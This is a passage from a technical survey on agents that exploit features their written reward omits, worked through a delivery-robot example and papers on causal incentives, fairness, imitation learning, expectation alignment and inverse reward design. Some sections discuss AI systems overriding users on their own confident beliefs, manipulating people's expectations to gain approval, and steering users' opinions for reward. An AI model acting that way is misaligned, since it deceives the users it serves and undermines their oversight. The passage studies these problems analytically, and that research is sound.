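The user of the delivery robot has that freedom in principle, because they could order it to keep to the hall, but a user who does not know about the camera has no reason to give that order. Case A is also an extreme example of disagreement, since the user prefers the hall whether or not anyone is in the office. Xu shows that a principal who prefers the same action in every state never strictly gains by delegating, however much the agent knows.

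### Three meanings of "ignore"

An instruction to ignore occupancy could mean at least three different calculations.

The robot could average over the feature and choose the route a with the highest E[R(a, x)]. The blind robot has chosen this way so far, and its choice depends on the real odds. If the office were occupied 70 per cent of the time, the shortcut would average 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, and the robot would take it on every trip. The shortcut would then be worth 5.9 − 0.7 × 12 = −2.5 to the user.

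The robot could instead assume a default value x₀ and choose the route with the highest R(a, x₀). If the default is an empty office, the robot compares 5 with 1 and takes the hall, however often people are there. If the default is an occupied office, it compares 5 with 8 and always takes the shortcut. In case A, always taking the shortcut is worse than taking the hall, both in written reward and in worth to the user. Somebody has to pick the default, and the written reward doesn't show which value is safe.

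Under the strictest meaning of "ignore", the robot may use only policies that give each route the same probability whether or not the office is occupied, and it picks the best of those. This rule restricts the route the robot actually takes, so it also forbids indirect responses to occupancy. It allows interruptions, because a robot that always takes the shortcut obeys it.

When the heat camera is the robot's only evidence of whether the office is occupied, averaging and forbidding dependence lead to the same route. They differ once the robot can see something correlated with occupancy. Suppose the user removes the heat camera, but the robot's ordinary camera can see the light under the office door. The light is on 90 per cent of the time when the office is occupied and 10 per cent of the time when it is empty. Since the office is equally likely to be occupied or empty, a lit door means that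 it is occupied with probability 0.9. Averaging then values the shortcut at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3, so the robot takes it. When the door is dark, the shortcut's average value is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7, so the robot takes the hall.

This robot earns (7.3 + 5)/2 = 6.15 on average. It goes through an occupied office on 45 per cent of its trips, so it is worth 6.15 − 0.45 × 12 = 0.75 to the user. The heat camera originally reduced the robot's value to the user by 4.5, and removing it has restored only 0.25.

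A robot that averages could avoid this by refusing to update. If it kept the odds of occupancy at one half whatever the light showed, it would still value the shortcut at 4.5 and take the hall. The table compares the options for a robot that can see the light:

| What "ignore occupancy" means | Route when the door is lit | Route when it is dark | Expected written reward | Expected worth to the user |
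|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, using the light to update the odds | Shortcut | Hall | 6.15 | 0.75 |
| Average, with the odds fixed at one half | Hall | Hall | 5 | 5 |
| Assume the office is empty | Hall | Hall | 5 | 5 |
| Assume the office is occupied | Shortcut | Shortcut | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Forbid any dependence | Hall | Hall | 5 | 5 |

Forbidding dependence on the ignored feature is the most thorough option, but it can rule out useful behaviour. Suppose cleaners block the hall every evening, and the robot could avoid them by using a back corridor after six o'clock. People have usually left the office by then, so the robot's route would vary with occupancy. The rule would therefore prohibit the detour, even though it disturbs nobody. A robot that only held the odds of occupancy fixed could still use the clock to avoid the cleaners.

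### Tracing the dependence with a causal diagram

A real agent may have thousands of inputs, so its designer needs a systematic way to find the ones that carry an ignored feature. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams for this. These diagrams have a node for each variable, including the agent's decision and utility, and an arrow from each cause to its effects. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

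In their main example, a university uses a model to predict the grades of new students. The model sees each student's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and that affects their grade. Gender is assumed to have no effect on grades. The analysis has four steps:

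1. Check whether each observation is requisite, meaning that it could still carry information about the utility once the agent knows its other observations and its own decision. High school is requisite and gender is not.
2. Delete the arrows into the decision from observations that are not requisite.
3. To see whether a variable the agent does not observe could have value of information, add an arrow from it to the decision and repeat the first step. Race could not, because the high school already carries everything that race could reveal about the grade.
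4. To see whether a variable could have a response incentive, look for a path of arrows from it to the decision in the diagram left by step 2. Race has one, through high school.

The check for requisite observations uses a rule called d-separation. Information passes between A and C along a chain A → B → C, or from a common cause A ← B → C, unless the agent observes B. Where two arrows meet, as in A → B ← C, information passes between A and C only if the agent observes B or something that B affects.

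A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some change to the variable would change the decision. In the grade example, race can have a response incentive without value of information. A designer who asked only whether giving the model a student's race would improve its performance would miss the problem.

Everitt and colleagues propose removing high school from the inputs, which cuts the path from race to the prediction. Race then acquires value of information, so a new input that happened to correlate with race would bring the problem back. Similarly, each correlate that the user removes from the delivery robot's view increases what the robot could gain from the next one. While the robot can see the light under the door, a heat camera would raise its written reward by only 6.5 − 6.15 = 0.35. If the user covers the light as well, the camera would raise it by 1.5.

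The method needs a correct diagram, and it shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are. It can also miss a dependence that matters. Suppose the robot sees neither heat nor light but has a clock, and working hours predict occupancy as well as the light did. The hour affects both occupancy and the robot's route, but no path of arrows leads from occupancy to the route, so occupancy has no response incentive. If the manager sent everyone home one afternoon, the robot would still take the shortcut. On ordinary days, however, it would interrupt people as often as the robot that watches the light and be worth the same 0.75 to the user. Only a rule against statistical dependence between occupancy and the route would exclude this behavior.

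### Why deleting a sensitive input is not enough

Researchers who study fair prediction have dealt with this problem for years, because designers often delete race or sex from a model's inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" and gives an example of how it fails. An insurer predicts accidents from whether a driver has a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who ignores race will charge members of that group more.

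Suppose a driver's taste for red cars is x = u + a, where u is aggressiveness and a is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. If two drivers both have u = 2 but only the first belongs to the group, they score 3 and 2, and an insurer who sees only x charges the first driver more. An insurer who also sees a can subtract it and charge both the same. Kusner and colleagues show that ordinary linear regression makes this correction automatically when given both x and a.

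They propose a different standard. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with protected attribute A = a and other attributes X = x,

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′. To check this, one infers the person's background characteristics from what one can observe, changes the protected attribute, and recalculates everything that the attribute affects, including the prediction. Any predictor that uses only variables unaffected by the protected attribute passes. Everitt and colleagues later proved that every optimal policy fails this standard exactly when the attribute has a response incentive.

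The delivery robot passes the check if it would have gone the same way had the office been empty and all the background facts been the same. The robot that watches the light can fail, but the robot with the clock passes, because occupancy does not affect the time. Kusner and colleagues discuss gaps of this kind and argue that the causes of a protected attribute should normally be protected too. The user would then have to list the clock alongside occupancy, which would require knowing what causes occupancy.

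The researchers also measured how much accuracy is lost by requiring counterfactual fairness, using survey data on 21,790 American law students. They predicted first-year grades from race, sex, an entrance test and earlier grades. The typical error was 0.873 with all the inputs and 0.894 without race and sex. Two counterfactually fair predictors had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. Deleting race did not make the predictions fair, since they still shifted when the researchers changed a student's race in a simulation. The loss of accuracy was modest in this case, but the fair predictors depend on a causal model that data cannot fully confirm, because many different models fit the same observations.

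Blindness can even create a disparity. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call this introduced unfairness. They measure it as the size of the gap between two groups' average predictions minus the size of the gap between their average true outcomes. In one example, men and women are equally likely to pass the final test of a music course. A model predicts the result from an earlier test, which all the talented men pass but only 90 per cent of the talented women. Without access to gender, the model must treat a failed test the same way for everyone. Its predictions average about 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women, so it introduces a gap of 0.04. With access to gender, it can treat failing as weaker evidence about a woman's talent, and the gap disappears.

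Ashurst and colleagues prove that this remedy works in general when training rewards the model for predicting the expected outcome, as training with squared error does. An optimal predictor trained this way introduces no gap if the sensitive attribute is among its inputs.

The remedy depends on fair training labels. In another of their examples, reviewers consider degrees in mathematics and statistics equally good and score both at 5, but add 1 for men and subtract 1 for women. A model learns to predict these scores from the degree alone. Since 80 per cent of the mathematicians are men and 80 per cent of the statisticians are women, its best prediction is 5.6 for mathematics and 4.4 for statistics. Men then average 5.36 and women 4.64, a gap of 0.72. If the model were also given gender, it would reproduce the reviewers' full gap of 2. Withholding gender removes most of the bias, but the rest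 now appears as higher scores for mathematics than for statistics.

Case A resembles the biased reviewers more than the music test. The written reward is wrong about occupancy, so a robot that sees occupancy does slightly more harm than one that sees only a correlate. Blinding the agent is a poor remedy in the opposite situation, where the reward is right and the agent's other inputs are misleading. A designer cannot tell which situation applies just from the fact that the reward omits a feature.

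Using a default value has a similar weakness. Some fairness methods hold the sensitive attribute at a baseline value only along causal paths the designer considers unfair. Ashurst and colleagues warn that training may then move the effect to a path the designer considers fair, as happened with the degrees.

To estimate how often introduced unfairness occurs, they also generated 1,000 random models that met their conditions for it under well-behaved measures of error. In 16 per cent of them, the introduced gap was more than 0.01. This shows that the effect does not need a contrived example, but it is weak evidence of how common the effect is in deployed systems.

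### When extra inputs make a learned policy worse

The examples so far assume that extra information never lowers an agent's score on its own objective, but it sometimes does when the agent learns from data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies agents that learn by copying an expert. It gives the hypothetical example of a model trained to drive from video that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts the driver's braking very well, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after it has braked. The same model trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

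They found the effect in five simulated control tasks and games. When they added the expert's previous action to the inputs, the learned policies needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. They also reproduced earlier results from a driving simulator. A policy that could see the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that could not. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, although the results varied widely.

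These results do not contradict the proof that looking cannot lower the expected score. The proof assumes correct probabilities, and these policies' probabilities were wrong because the relationship they had learned stopped holding once they were in control.

The proposed remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of the inputs, try different subsets in the environment, and keep the one that earned the most reward. In several tasks, this worked nearly as well as policies trained without the misleading input. The choice of which inputs to ignore depended on these trials, not on whether the reward included them.

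Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal explanation. They point out that the learner in these experiments observes all the relevant variables, so no hidden variable distorts the relationships between them. They attribute the failures to limited data or policies too simple to match the expert. Small errors then lead the learner into situations that the expert rarely demonstrated, where it makes more errors. On this account, designers can keep the extra input if they train the agent on a wider range of situations. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain imitation did very well on the field's usual benchmarks, which they considered too easy to reveal the problem.

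Later work on physical robots partly supports them. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested robots on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Adding past camera images lowered the success rate on two tasks, from 40 to 25 per cent and from 11 per cent to zero, and raised it modestly on the other two. The researchers attribute the failures to training data that covers too few of the possible histories. Their own method shows the robot only a few important past images, chosen by a vision-language model. It averaged 54 per cent success across the four tasks, against 13 per cent for the policy that saw the full history, though on one task that policy caught up when trained on enough additional demonstrations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that longer histories worked readily in all but one of its tasks, and suggests causal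 confusion as a possible reason for the exception.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, train a small network to correct a large robot model's actions by copying a human operator who sometimes takes over. The correct output is the operator's action minus the large model's action. They prove that if the small network can see the large model's action, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. The small network then cancels the large model's contribution instead of building on it, however much data it has. They therefore withhold the large model's action from the small network. With two hours of human data, their full method raised the success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10 to 53 per cent.

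The problem also affects learned rewards. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which models learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Even after many comparisons, the learned rewards depended on features that were irrelevant to what people wanted.

This research supports withholding inputs that mislead a learner, which is different from withholding inputs that the reward omits. Occupancy does not mislead the robot in case A, which does harm because it predicts its travel time correctly.

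### What a blind agent can still change

A blind policy prevents an agent from responding to a feature, but the agent may still affect that feature. For example, a robot that cannot detect vases may still break them. Restricting what the robot observes does nothing to prevent this harm, which penalties on side effects address directly.

An agent can also have a reason to change a feature that it cannot see. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable. Such an incentive is possible whenever a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility, even if the agent does not observe the variable. In their example, a recommender system gets more clicks by changing its users' opinions. They propose changing the system's objective but not its inputs, by rewarding it for the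 clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences.

The delivery robot would have the same kind of incentive if it had a loudspeaker. Suppose announcing a delivery always brings someone to the office to open the door. A robot with no camera could then announce every delivery and take the shortcut, earning 8 per trip instead of 5. This policy is blind, since the robot does the same thing whether or not anyone was already in the office. But every trip interrupts someone and is worth 8 − 12 = −4 to the user, compared with an average of 0.5 for the robot with the heat camera.

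## The view that the agent should behave as the user expects

On this view, the agent should do what the user expected when they wrote the reward. A user who does not know that the delivery robot has a heat camera expects the robot to keep to the hall, so it should. A blind robot takes the same route in case A, but the two views differ in other cases, such as when the robot has a loudspeaker. A blind robot would announce its deliveries so that someone opened the door, while a robot that followed the user's expectations would stay quiet, because the user never expected it to summon anyone.

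### Expectations as limits on visits

Mechergui and Sreedharan formalize this view as a theory called Expectation Alignment, which uses two models of the same task. The robot's model consists of the possible states of the world, the robot's actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the starting state, and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is a number below 1 that makes later events count for less. The user's model has the same parts, but they represent what the user believes about the robot and its surroundings.

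The theory describes what the user expects in terms of how often the robot visits each state. A policy's occupancy frequency for a state, x(s), is the sum of the probabilities of being in that state at each step t, weighted by γᵗ. If γ is 0.9 and the robot is certain to be in a state at step 2 but never at any other step, that state's frequency is 0.81. A state that the robot never enters has a frequency of 0.

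An expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as = or >, and a number. "Never drive through an occupied office" becomes ⟨{occupied office}, =, 0⟩, and "deliver the parcel" becomes ⟨{delivered}, >, 0⟩. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't suppose that people think in such numbers, only that this format can express what they want. Three definitions follow:

- A reward is human-sufficient if, in the user's model, every policy that the user thinks the robot might choose satisfies every expectation.
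- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if, in the robot's model, at least one optimal policy violates an expectation.
- A policy is expectation-aligned if it satisfies every expectation in the robot's model.

In case A, the reward is human-sufficient for a user who does not know about the camera, because this user expects the robot to take the hall. The reward is also misspecified, because the robot's best policy goes through an occupied office on half of its trips.

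Always taking the hall is expectation-aligned. Taking the shortcut only when the office is empty is also expectation-aligned, and it interrupts nobody but earns only 3. The definition does not rank the policies that meet the user's expectations, so a designer would need to add a rule, such as choosing the one with the highest written reward, which would make the robot take the hall.

Users could in principle give the robot a list of their expectations instead of a reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan object that the list might be very long, and that people would leave out states they wrongly consider impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

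### When the robot distinguishes more states than the user

The formal definitions give both models the same states, but Mechergui and Sreedharan remark that the framework still holds if there is a surjective mapping from the robot's states to the user's, meaning that each robot state corresponds to one user state and each user state to at least one robot state. They expect such a mapping to exist whenever the user's model is a simplified version of the robot's.

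An ignored feature creates this situation. The delivery robot's heat camera lets it distinguish "at the start, office occupied" from "at the start, office empty". The user thinks the robot cannot tell these apart, so the user's model has a single state, "at the start". In that model, the robot chooses the shortcut and then finds the office occupied or empty, with equal probability. In the robot's model, it knows whether the office is occupied before it chooses. Checking an expectation about one of the user's states therefore means adding up the frequencies of all the robot states that correspond to that state.

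A user who has never thought about occupancy has an even coarser model, which treats "in the office" as one state. This user cannot expect the robot to avoid interruptions, but can still expect it to stay out of the office. A robot that used its camera to time its shortcuts would violate that expectation on half of its trips. The framework can protect people from a harm they have never considered if they expected the robot to take a particular route. It does not protect an unaware user who expected only that the parcel would arrive.

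### When no reward looks right to the user

Mechergui and Sreedharan's first theorem is that in some cases every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. Their proof uses an agent with two switches. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing afterwards. The user expects the agent to reach the safe state and never the unsafe one. The user believes the left switch leads to the safe state, but the right switch does.

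Let r(left) and r(right) be the rewards for pressing each switch. The proof has three steps:

1. For the reward to look right to the user, pressing left must be optimal in the user's model. This requires r(left) ≥ r(right).
2. The reward depends only on which switch the agent presses, so pressing left is also optimal in the agent's model.
3. In the agent's model, the left switch leads to the unsafe state. An optimal policy therefore violates the user's expectations, and the reward is misspecified.

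A reward with r(right) > r(left) would make the agent reach the safe state, but the user would reject it because they believe it leads to the unsafe one. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single true reward of the kind that methods such as inverse reward design try to recover. The user's expectations, in contrast, apply in both models, and an agent that knew them would press the right-hand switch.

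The proof requires that the user cannot reward end states directly, because a reward of 1 for the safe state and 0 for the unsafe one would work in both models. The example therefore shows that a reward for actions may fail to convey what the user wants when the user is wrong about what those actions do, which is a narrower conclusion than that no true reward exists. Case A is not an example of the theorem either, since a penalty of 12 for each interruption makes the hall optimal in both models.

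### Working out the expectations by asking

The robot does not know the user's expectations, so it has to infer them from the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for a simple version of this problem. In this version, the robot must visit the user's goal states and never visit the user's forbidden states. The user assumes that the robot will follow an optimal policy, and the robot knows the user's model exactly.

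The robot can immediately rule out many candidates for forbidden states and goals. If an optimal policy in the user's model visits a state, the user cannot have meant to forbid that state, or they would have rejected the reward. If an optimal policy misses a state, that state cannot be a goal. A very low or very high reward is an unreliable sign that a state is forbidden or a goal, because people also use rewards to hint at how to do a task, and they may ignore states that they think the robot is certain to reach or avoid.

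The algorithm uses linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. A policy's expected reward has this form, Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), where x(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s. The frequencies must satisfy one equation for each state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = δ(s, s₀) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s).

Here δ(s, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for any other, and T(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ leads from s′ to s. The equation says that visits to a state come from starting there or arriving from somewhere else. The algorithm then works as follows:

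1. Find the highest expected reward, V*, in the user's model.
2. For each state, find the policy that earns V* and visits the state as often as possible. If even this policy never visits it, the state may be forbidden.
3. For each state, look for a policy that earns V* without visiting it. If there is none, the state may be a goal.
4. In the robot's model, look for a policy that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possible goal. Each state has a variable d that measures how far the policy falls short, and the program minimises the sum of these variables.
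5. If every d is 0, follow the policy. Otherwise, ask the user about the states where d is positive, for example "do I need to avoid this?" Turn each yes into a strict constraint, drop the states that don't matter and return to step 4.

The process ends when the robot finds an acceptable policy, establishes that none exists, or runs out of states to ask about. In step 4, the paper requires x + d ≥ 0 for each possible goal, but every policy meets this condition, so a working program needs a small positive threshold instead of zero.

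In case A, the possibly forbidden states are the occupied office and the empty office, and the possible goals include the hall and the delivery. Taking the hall avoids both states and achieves all the possible goals, so the robot takes it without asking. If cleaners block the hall in the evening, the robot asks whether it may use the back corridor. A strict rule against letting behavior depend on occupancy would prohibit that detour.

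Real users do not always predict the best policy. In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore assume that the user may have had any sufficiently likely policy in mind. The probability of a policy worth V is proportional to e^(βV), where a larger β means a more accurate user. The robot then has more to ask about, because a state may be forbidden if any of these policies avoids it and may be a goal if any of them visits it. At β = 1, the user of the delivery robot would be only about 1.6 times as likely to have had the hall in mind as the shortcut. If both count as likely enough, the office could be either a goal or forbidden, and the robot learns very little from the reward.

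Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 squares, in which the user's model contained a mistake. In the one most like case A, the robot could use a moving walkway that the user did not know about. On average, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions, depending on the kind and size of grid, and took under four minutes. It never violated an expectation. An earlier method that also asks questions, minimax-regret querying, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design took less than a second but violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

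The comparison gives the new algorithm an advantage, because the simplified version of inverse reward design could not ask questions. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of asking questions than for the value of the framework. The program also answered its own questions from the true list of expectations. The guarantee against violations requires a correct model of what the user believes.

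### Expected outcomes and expected behaviour

"Behave as the user expects" can mean producing the outcome the user expects or acting the way the user expects. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) aims only at the outcome. In its example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea and suggests that it fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good tea leaves from the cupboard and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders. If it made tea the easiest way, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

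The robot simulates the user's plan in the user's model. The predicted final state must contain everything the user wants, along with facts that do not matter, such as the robot having used a ladder. If the robot cannot bring about the whole state, it asks about individual facts. It considers a fact more likely to matter if wanting it would explain the length of the user's plan. For example, a plan that uses a ladder suggests that the user wants good tea, because the ladder would be wasted effort if any tea would do. In the tea example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average. In 13 of 25 standard planning problems, it did not need to ask any, because it could achieve everything the user's plan would have achieved.

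The distinction matters for the delivery robot if the user is wrong about the office. Suppose that someone has propped the office door open, so the shortcut takes 2 minutes whether or not anyone is there. The robot knows this, but the user still thinks that the shortcut takes 9 minutes when the office is empty. The four approaches then give different results:

| What the robot does | Office occupied | Office empty | Expected written reward | Expected worth to the user |
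|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses everything it sees | Shortcut | Shortcut | 8 | 2 |
| Follows the best blind policy | Shortcut | Shortcut | 8 | 2 |
| Takes the route the user expects | Hall | Hall | 5 | 5 |
| Delivers and interrupts nobody, as the user expects | Hall | Shortcut | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The last robot does best for the user, and it needs the camera to do so. Blinding it would make the user worse off.

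Both papers assume that the robot knows exactly what the user believes. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist does not know about the metro and expects to pass certain landmarks on the way, so does not think to mention them. A robot that sends the tourist by metro has followed the request, but the tourist misses the landmarks.

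Their robot has a set of possible user models. In each, it looks for bottlenecks, which are states that every path to the goal passes through. A user has no reason to request such a state, because it seems unavoidable. The robot then asks which bottlenecks the user wants, starting with any that it cannot reach. On grids of 64 squares, it asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a method that asked about every bottleneck. It asked fewer questions in three of the four environments, but not in the fourth. These tests also used simulated users, with only three runs for each setting.

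### Policy alignment

Abram Demski, in *Policy Alignment* (2018), defends a related idea from decision theory. Many proposals for value alignment would have an AI learn what the user values and then pursue it using the AI's own beliefs. Demski argues that the AI should use the user's beliefs as well. If the AI has evidence e, it should choose the action a that maximises

E_user[U_user | the AI takes action a when it has evidence e].

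U_user is how much the user values the result, and E_user is the expectation based on the user's beliefs. An AI that learned only the user's values would replace E_user with an expectation based on its own beliefs.

One reason for the proposal is that a person's choices do not reveal their beliefs and values separately. An interruption with a probability of 1/2 and a loss of 12 has the same expected loss, 6, as one with a probability of 1/4 and a loss of 24. Someone who appears to ignore a possibility may think it very unlikely or may not care about it. Demski's AI does not need to know which, only the combination of beliefs and values that determines what the user would choose.

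The other reason is that the AI and the user may disagree about a plan. Suppose the AI is confident that a plan will turn out well by the user's own values, the user is confident that it will turn out badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that acts on its own beliefs goes ahead, but a policy-aligned AI does not, because the user would not want it to.

In the discussion below the post, Demski gives an example in which the two kinds of AI earn different amounts of money. A predictor puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts the AI will take half of the contents, and $10 if it predicts the AI will take everything. The AI can prove in advance what the predictor will do, so it knows how much is in the box, but the user does not.

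An AI that relies on its own knowledge takes everything, because it knows how much is in the box and all of it is more than half. The predictor foresees this, so the AI gets $10. A policy-aligned AI judges policies by the user's beliefs, under which a policy of taking half leads to a box with $1,000 and a gain of $500, while a policy of taking everything leads to a gain of $10. The AI therefore takes half and gets $500.

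If the predictor is right with probability q, taking half earns 500q + 5(1 − q) on average, and taking everything earns 10q + 1,000(1 − q). Taking half is better when q is above about 0.67, so the predictor does not need to be perfect.

A commenter objects that the first AI loses because it reasons badly about predictors, and that an AI with a better decision theory could get the $500 using its own beliefs. Demski agrees this is possible if the AI reasons as though it did not yet have the proof. But its designers would then have to decide how much knowledge it should set aside. It would take everything and get $10 if it set aside too little, and would no longer understand its situation well enough to act sensibly if it set aside too much. Demski proposes using what the user knows. The example does not show that this is the only workable choice, and few real decisions involve such a predictor.

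### Feedback that reflects mistaken beliefs

These theories assume that what people tell an agent depends on how they think the world works. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested this with 211 people, most of them students at Arizona State University. Participants helped plan a route for Elfie, an elf who crosses a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. They all had the same goal, which was to get the cookie without falling in.

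In the first stage of the experiment, participants saw the ground as either dry grass or ice, rated how likely Elfie was to slip beside a hole and drew some routes. The researchers used these answers to adjust for differences between participants. In the second stage, they told each participant, at random, either that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were completely safe, or that the ground was slippery and Elfie could fall in from an edge. Participants rated the danger again and then gave three kinds of feedback on planned routes: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles to stop Elfie and make her replan. They never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they could not learn from the results.

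The researchers scored feedback by whether it favoured the best routes for stable or for slippery ground. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much the "stable" and "slippery" messages affected feedback by changing perceived danger. On grass, the "stable" message lowered perceived danger by 1.33 standard deviations compared with the "slippery" message. This change in belief moved feedback 0.59 standard deviations towards the riskier routes (95 per cent interval 0.29 to 0.92). On ice, the corresponding shift in feedback was 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55). The researchers found no evidence that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback.

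The messages also affected feedback in ways that the danger ratings did not capture, by 0.48 standard deviations on grass and 0.66 on ice. Some participants may have given the feedback they thought the message was meant to produce, although the researchers had worded it as a description of the ground to discourage this. The researchers also randomised the messages but not the beliefs, so other differences between participants could explain part of the link between belief and feedback. Even so, people with the same goal gave different feedback because they had read different descriptions of the ground. An agent that treated the feedback as pure preference could conclude that some people like long routes, when they only think that the short one is dangerous.

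The beliefs in Shaheen and colleagues' study were about the ground, but beliefs about the agent can have a similar effect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found this in an experiment with a simulated self-driving car. Before comparing pairs of driving videos, some participants watched the car drive well and others watched it crash. Those who had seen it crash preferred cautious driving more often. The effect was small, and neither group differed detectably from a third group that had seen no introductory video. The analysis covered 138 people and included only their most confident answers.

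### The cost of meeting a mistaken expectation

The main objection to this view is that the agent doesn't use all it knows. When the office door is propped open, a robot that takes the expected route gets 1.5 less per trip than it would under the best policy for the user. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm has the same weakness, because the robot asks questions only when it cannot meet every expectation the user might have. Taking the hall meets them all, so the robot never asks whether it may use the empty office, even though that route is better. Tulli and colleagues suggest studying whether people would accept more questions if the answers made the agent much more efficient.

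One commenter on *Policy Alignment* objects more strongly. They do not want a helper that does what they think they would prefer, because the point of a more intelligent helper is that it can achieve things they could not have foreseen.

An agent can use its own knowledge to achieve the outcome that the user expects. For example, an agent with two switches presses the one that the user believes is unsafe, because it knows that this switch will produce the outcome the user expects.

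Demski's proposal goes further, because the user judges a policy that covers what the agent might observe. The user of the delivery robot can consider the policy "take the shortcut when you see an empty office and an open door", even if they believe the door is closed. Suppose the user trusts the robot to recognise an empty office, and thinks a report of an open door is right with probability t. The user then expects the shortcut to be worth 8t + (1 − t), which exceeds the hall's 5 if t is above 4/7. A policy-aligned robot can therefore use anything the user would trust it to know. It can also search for plans the user would never have thought of.

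The remaining case is an agent whose knowledge the user has no reason to trust. Another commenter imagines an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but cannot explain how, and argues that it should surely buy the ticket even though the user would object. Demski replies that a user who considers the AI reliable about lotteries would approve of it buying tickets in such cases. A user with good reason to think it unreliable should not want it to act on its confidence, because an AI that was wrong could be just as confident. The commenter would be satisfied with an AI that had a perfect picture of the world and of the user's values, even if it could not justify itself, but doubts that anyone can build one in practice. Demski answers that people would have no reason to trust such an AI and might reasonably want to shut it down. The two therefore disagree partly about whether it is enough for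 an agent to know better, or whether people must also be able to tell that it does.

In a compromise from the same discussion, the AI acts on its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what the user would approve. With the door propped open, the robot would tell the user and ask before using the office.

The agent or its developers can also correct the user's expectation instead of meeting it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people how an agent currently behaves before asking for their preferences. Their simulations gave mixed evidence that accurate beliefs help. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 after training on preferences that accounted for the random moves and −8.45 after training on preferences that assumed it made no mistakes. But when it moved at random a tenth of the time, the preferences that assumed no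 mistakes led to the better score, 3.11 against 1.47.

An agent that can change people's expectations could also manipulate people. If it needs their approval, it could explain its plans in whatever way is most likely to get it. Dandekar and colleagues therefore distinguish calibration, which shows people a representative sample of what the agent does, from manipulation, which hides its failures. A robot that showed the user only its evening trips would make them believe it never interrupts anyone.

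Corrections are hardest when the user has no concept of what the agent observes. Demski acknowledges that an AI's evidence may include parts no human could understand, and suggests that the AI choose among simpler descriptions of its policy. Demski does not find this entirely satisfactory, because it is unclear what would make such a description correct.

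## The view that the omission is evidence about what the user wants

On this view, the agent should consider why the user's reward leaves a feature out, and use that to estimate the user's full preferences. It can then use everything it observes to serve those estimated preferences instead of the written reward. Suppose the office door is propped open and the delivery robot has concluded that its user dislikes interruptions. The robot will take the shortcut through the office when the office is empty, even if the user expected it to take the hall.

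### The written reward as an observation

*Inverse Reward Design* turns this idea into a calculation. People choose a reward with a particular setting in mind, called the design setting, and try to make sure that it leads to good behaviour there. The written reward is therefore evidence about what they want in the design setting, but it may not be evidence about what they want elsewhere.

In the paper's model, a route ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(ξ). The designer's true weights are w*, and the weights she writes are w̃. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes the robot would take in the design setting if it followed w̃. The model assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she values:

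P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

A larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

Z(w*) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by it makes the inference depend on how much better the written reward does than the alternatives. Calculating it exactly would require working out the robot's behaviour under every possible reward, so the researchers approximate it. One of their methods uses a random sample of rewards, and another treats the written reward as though the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

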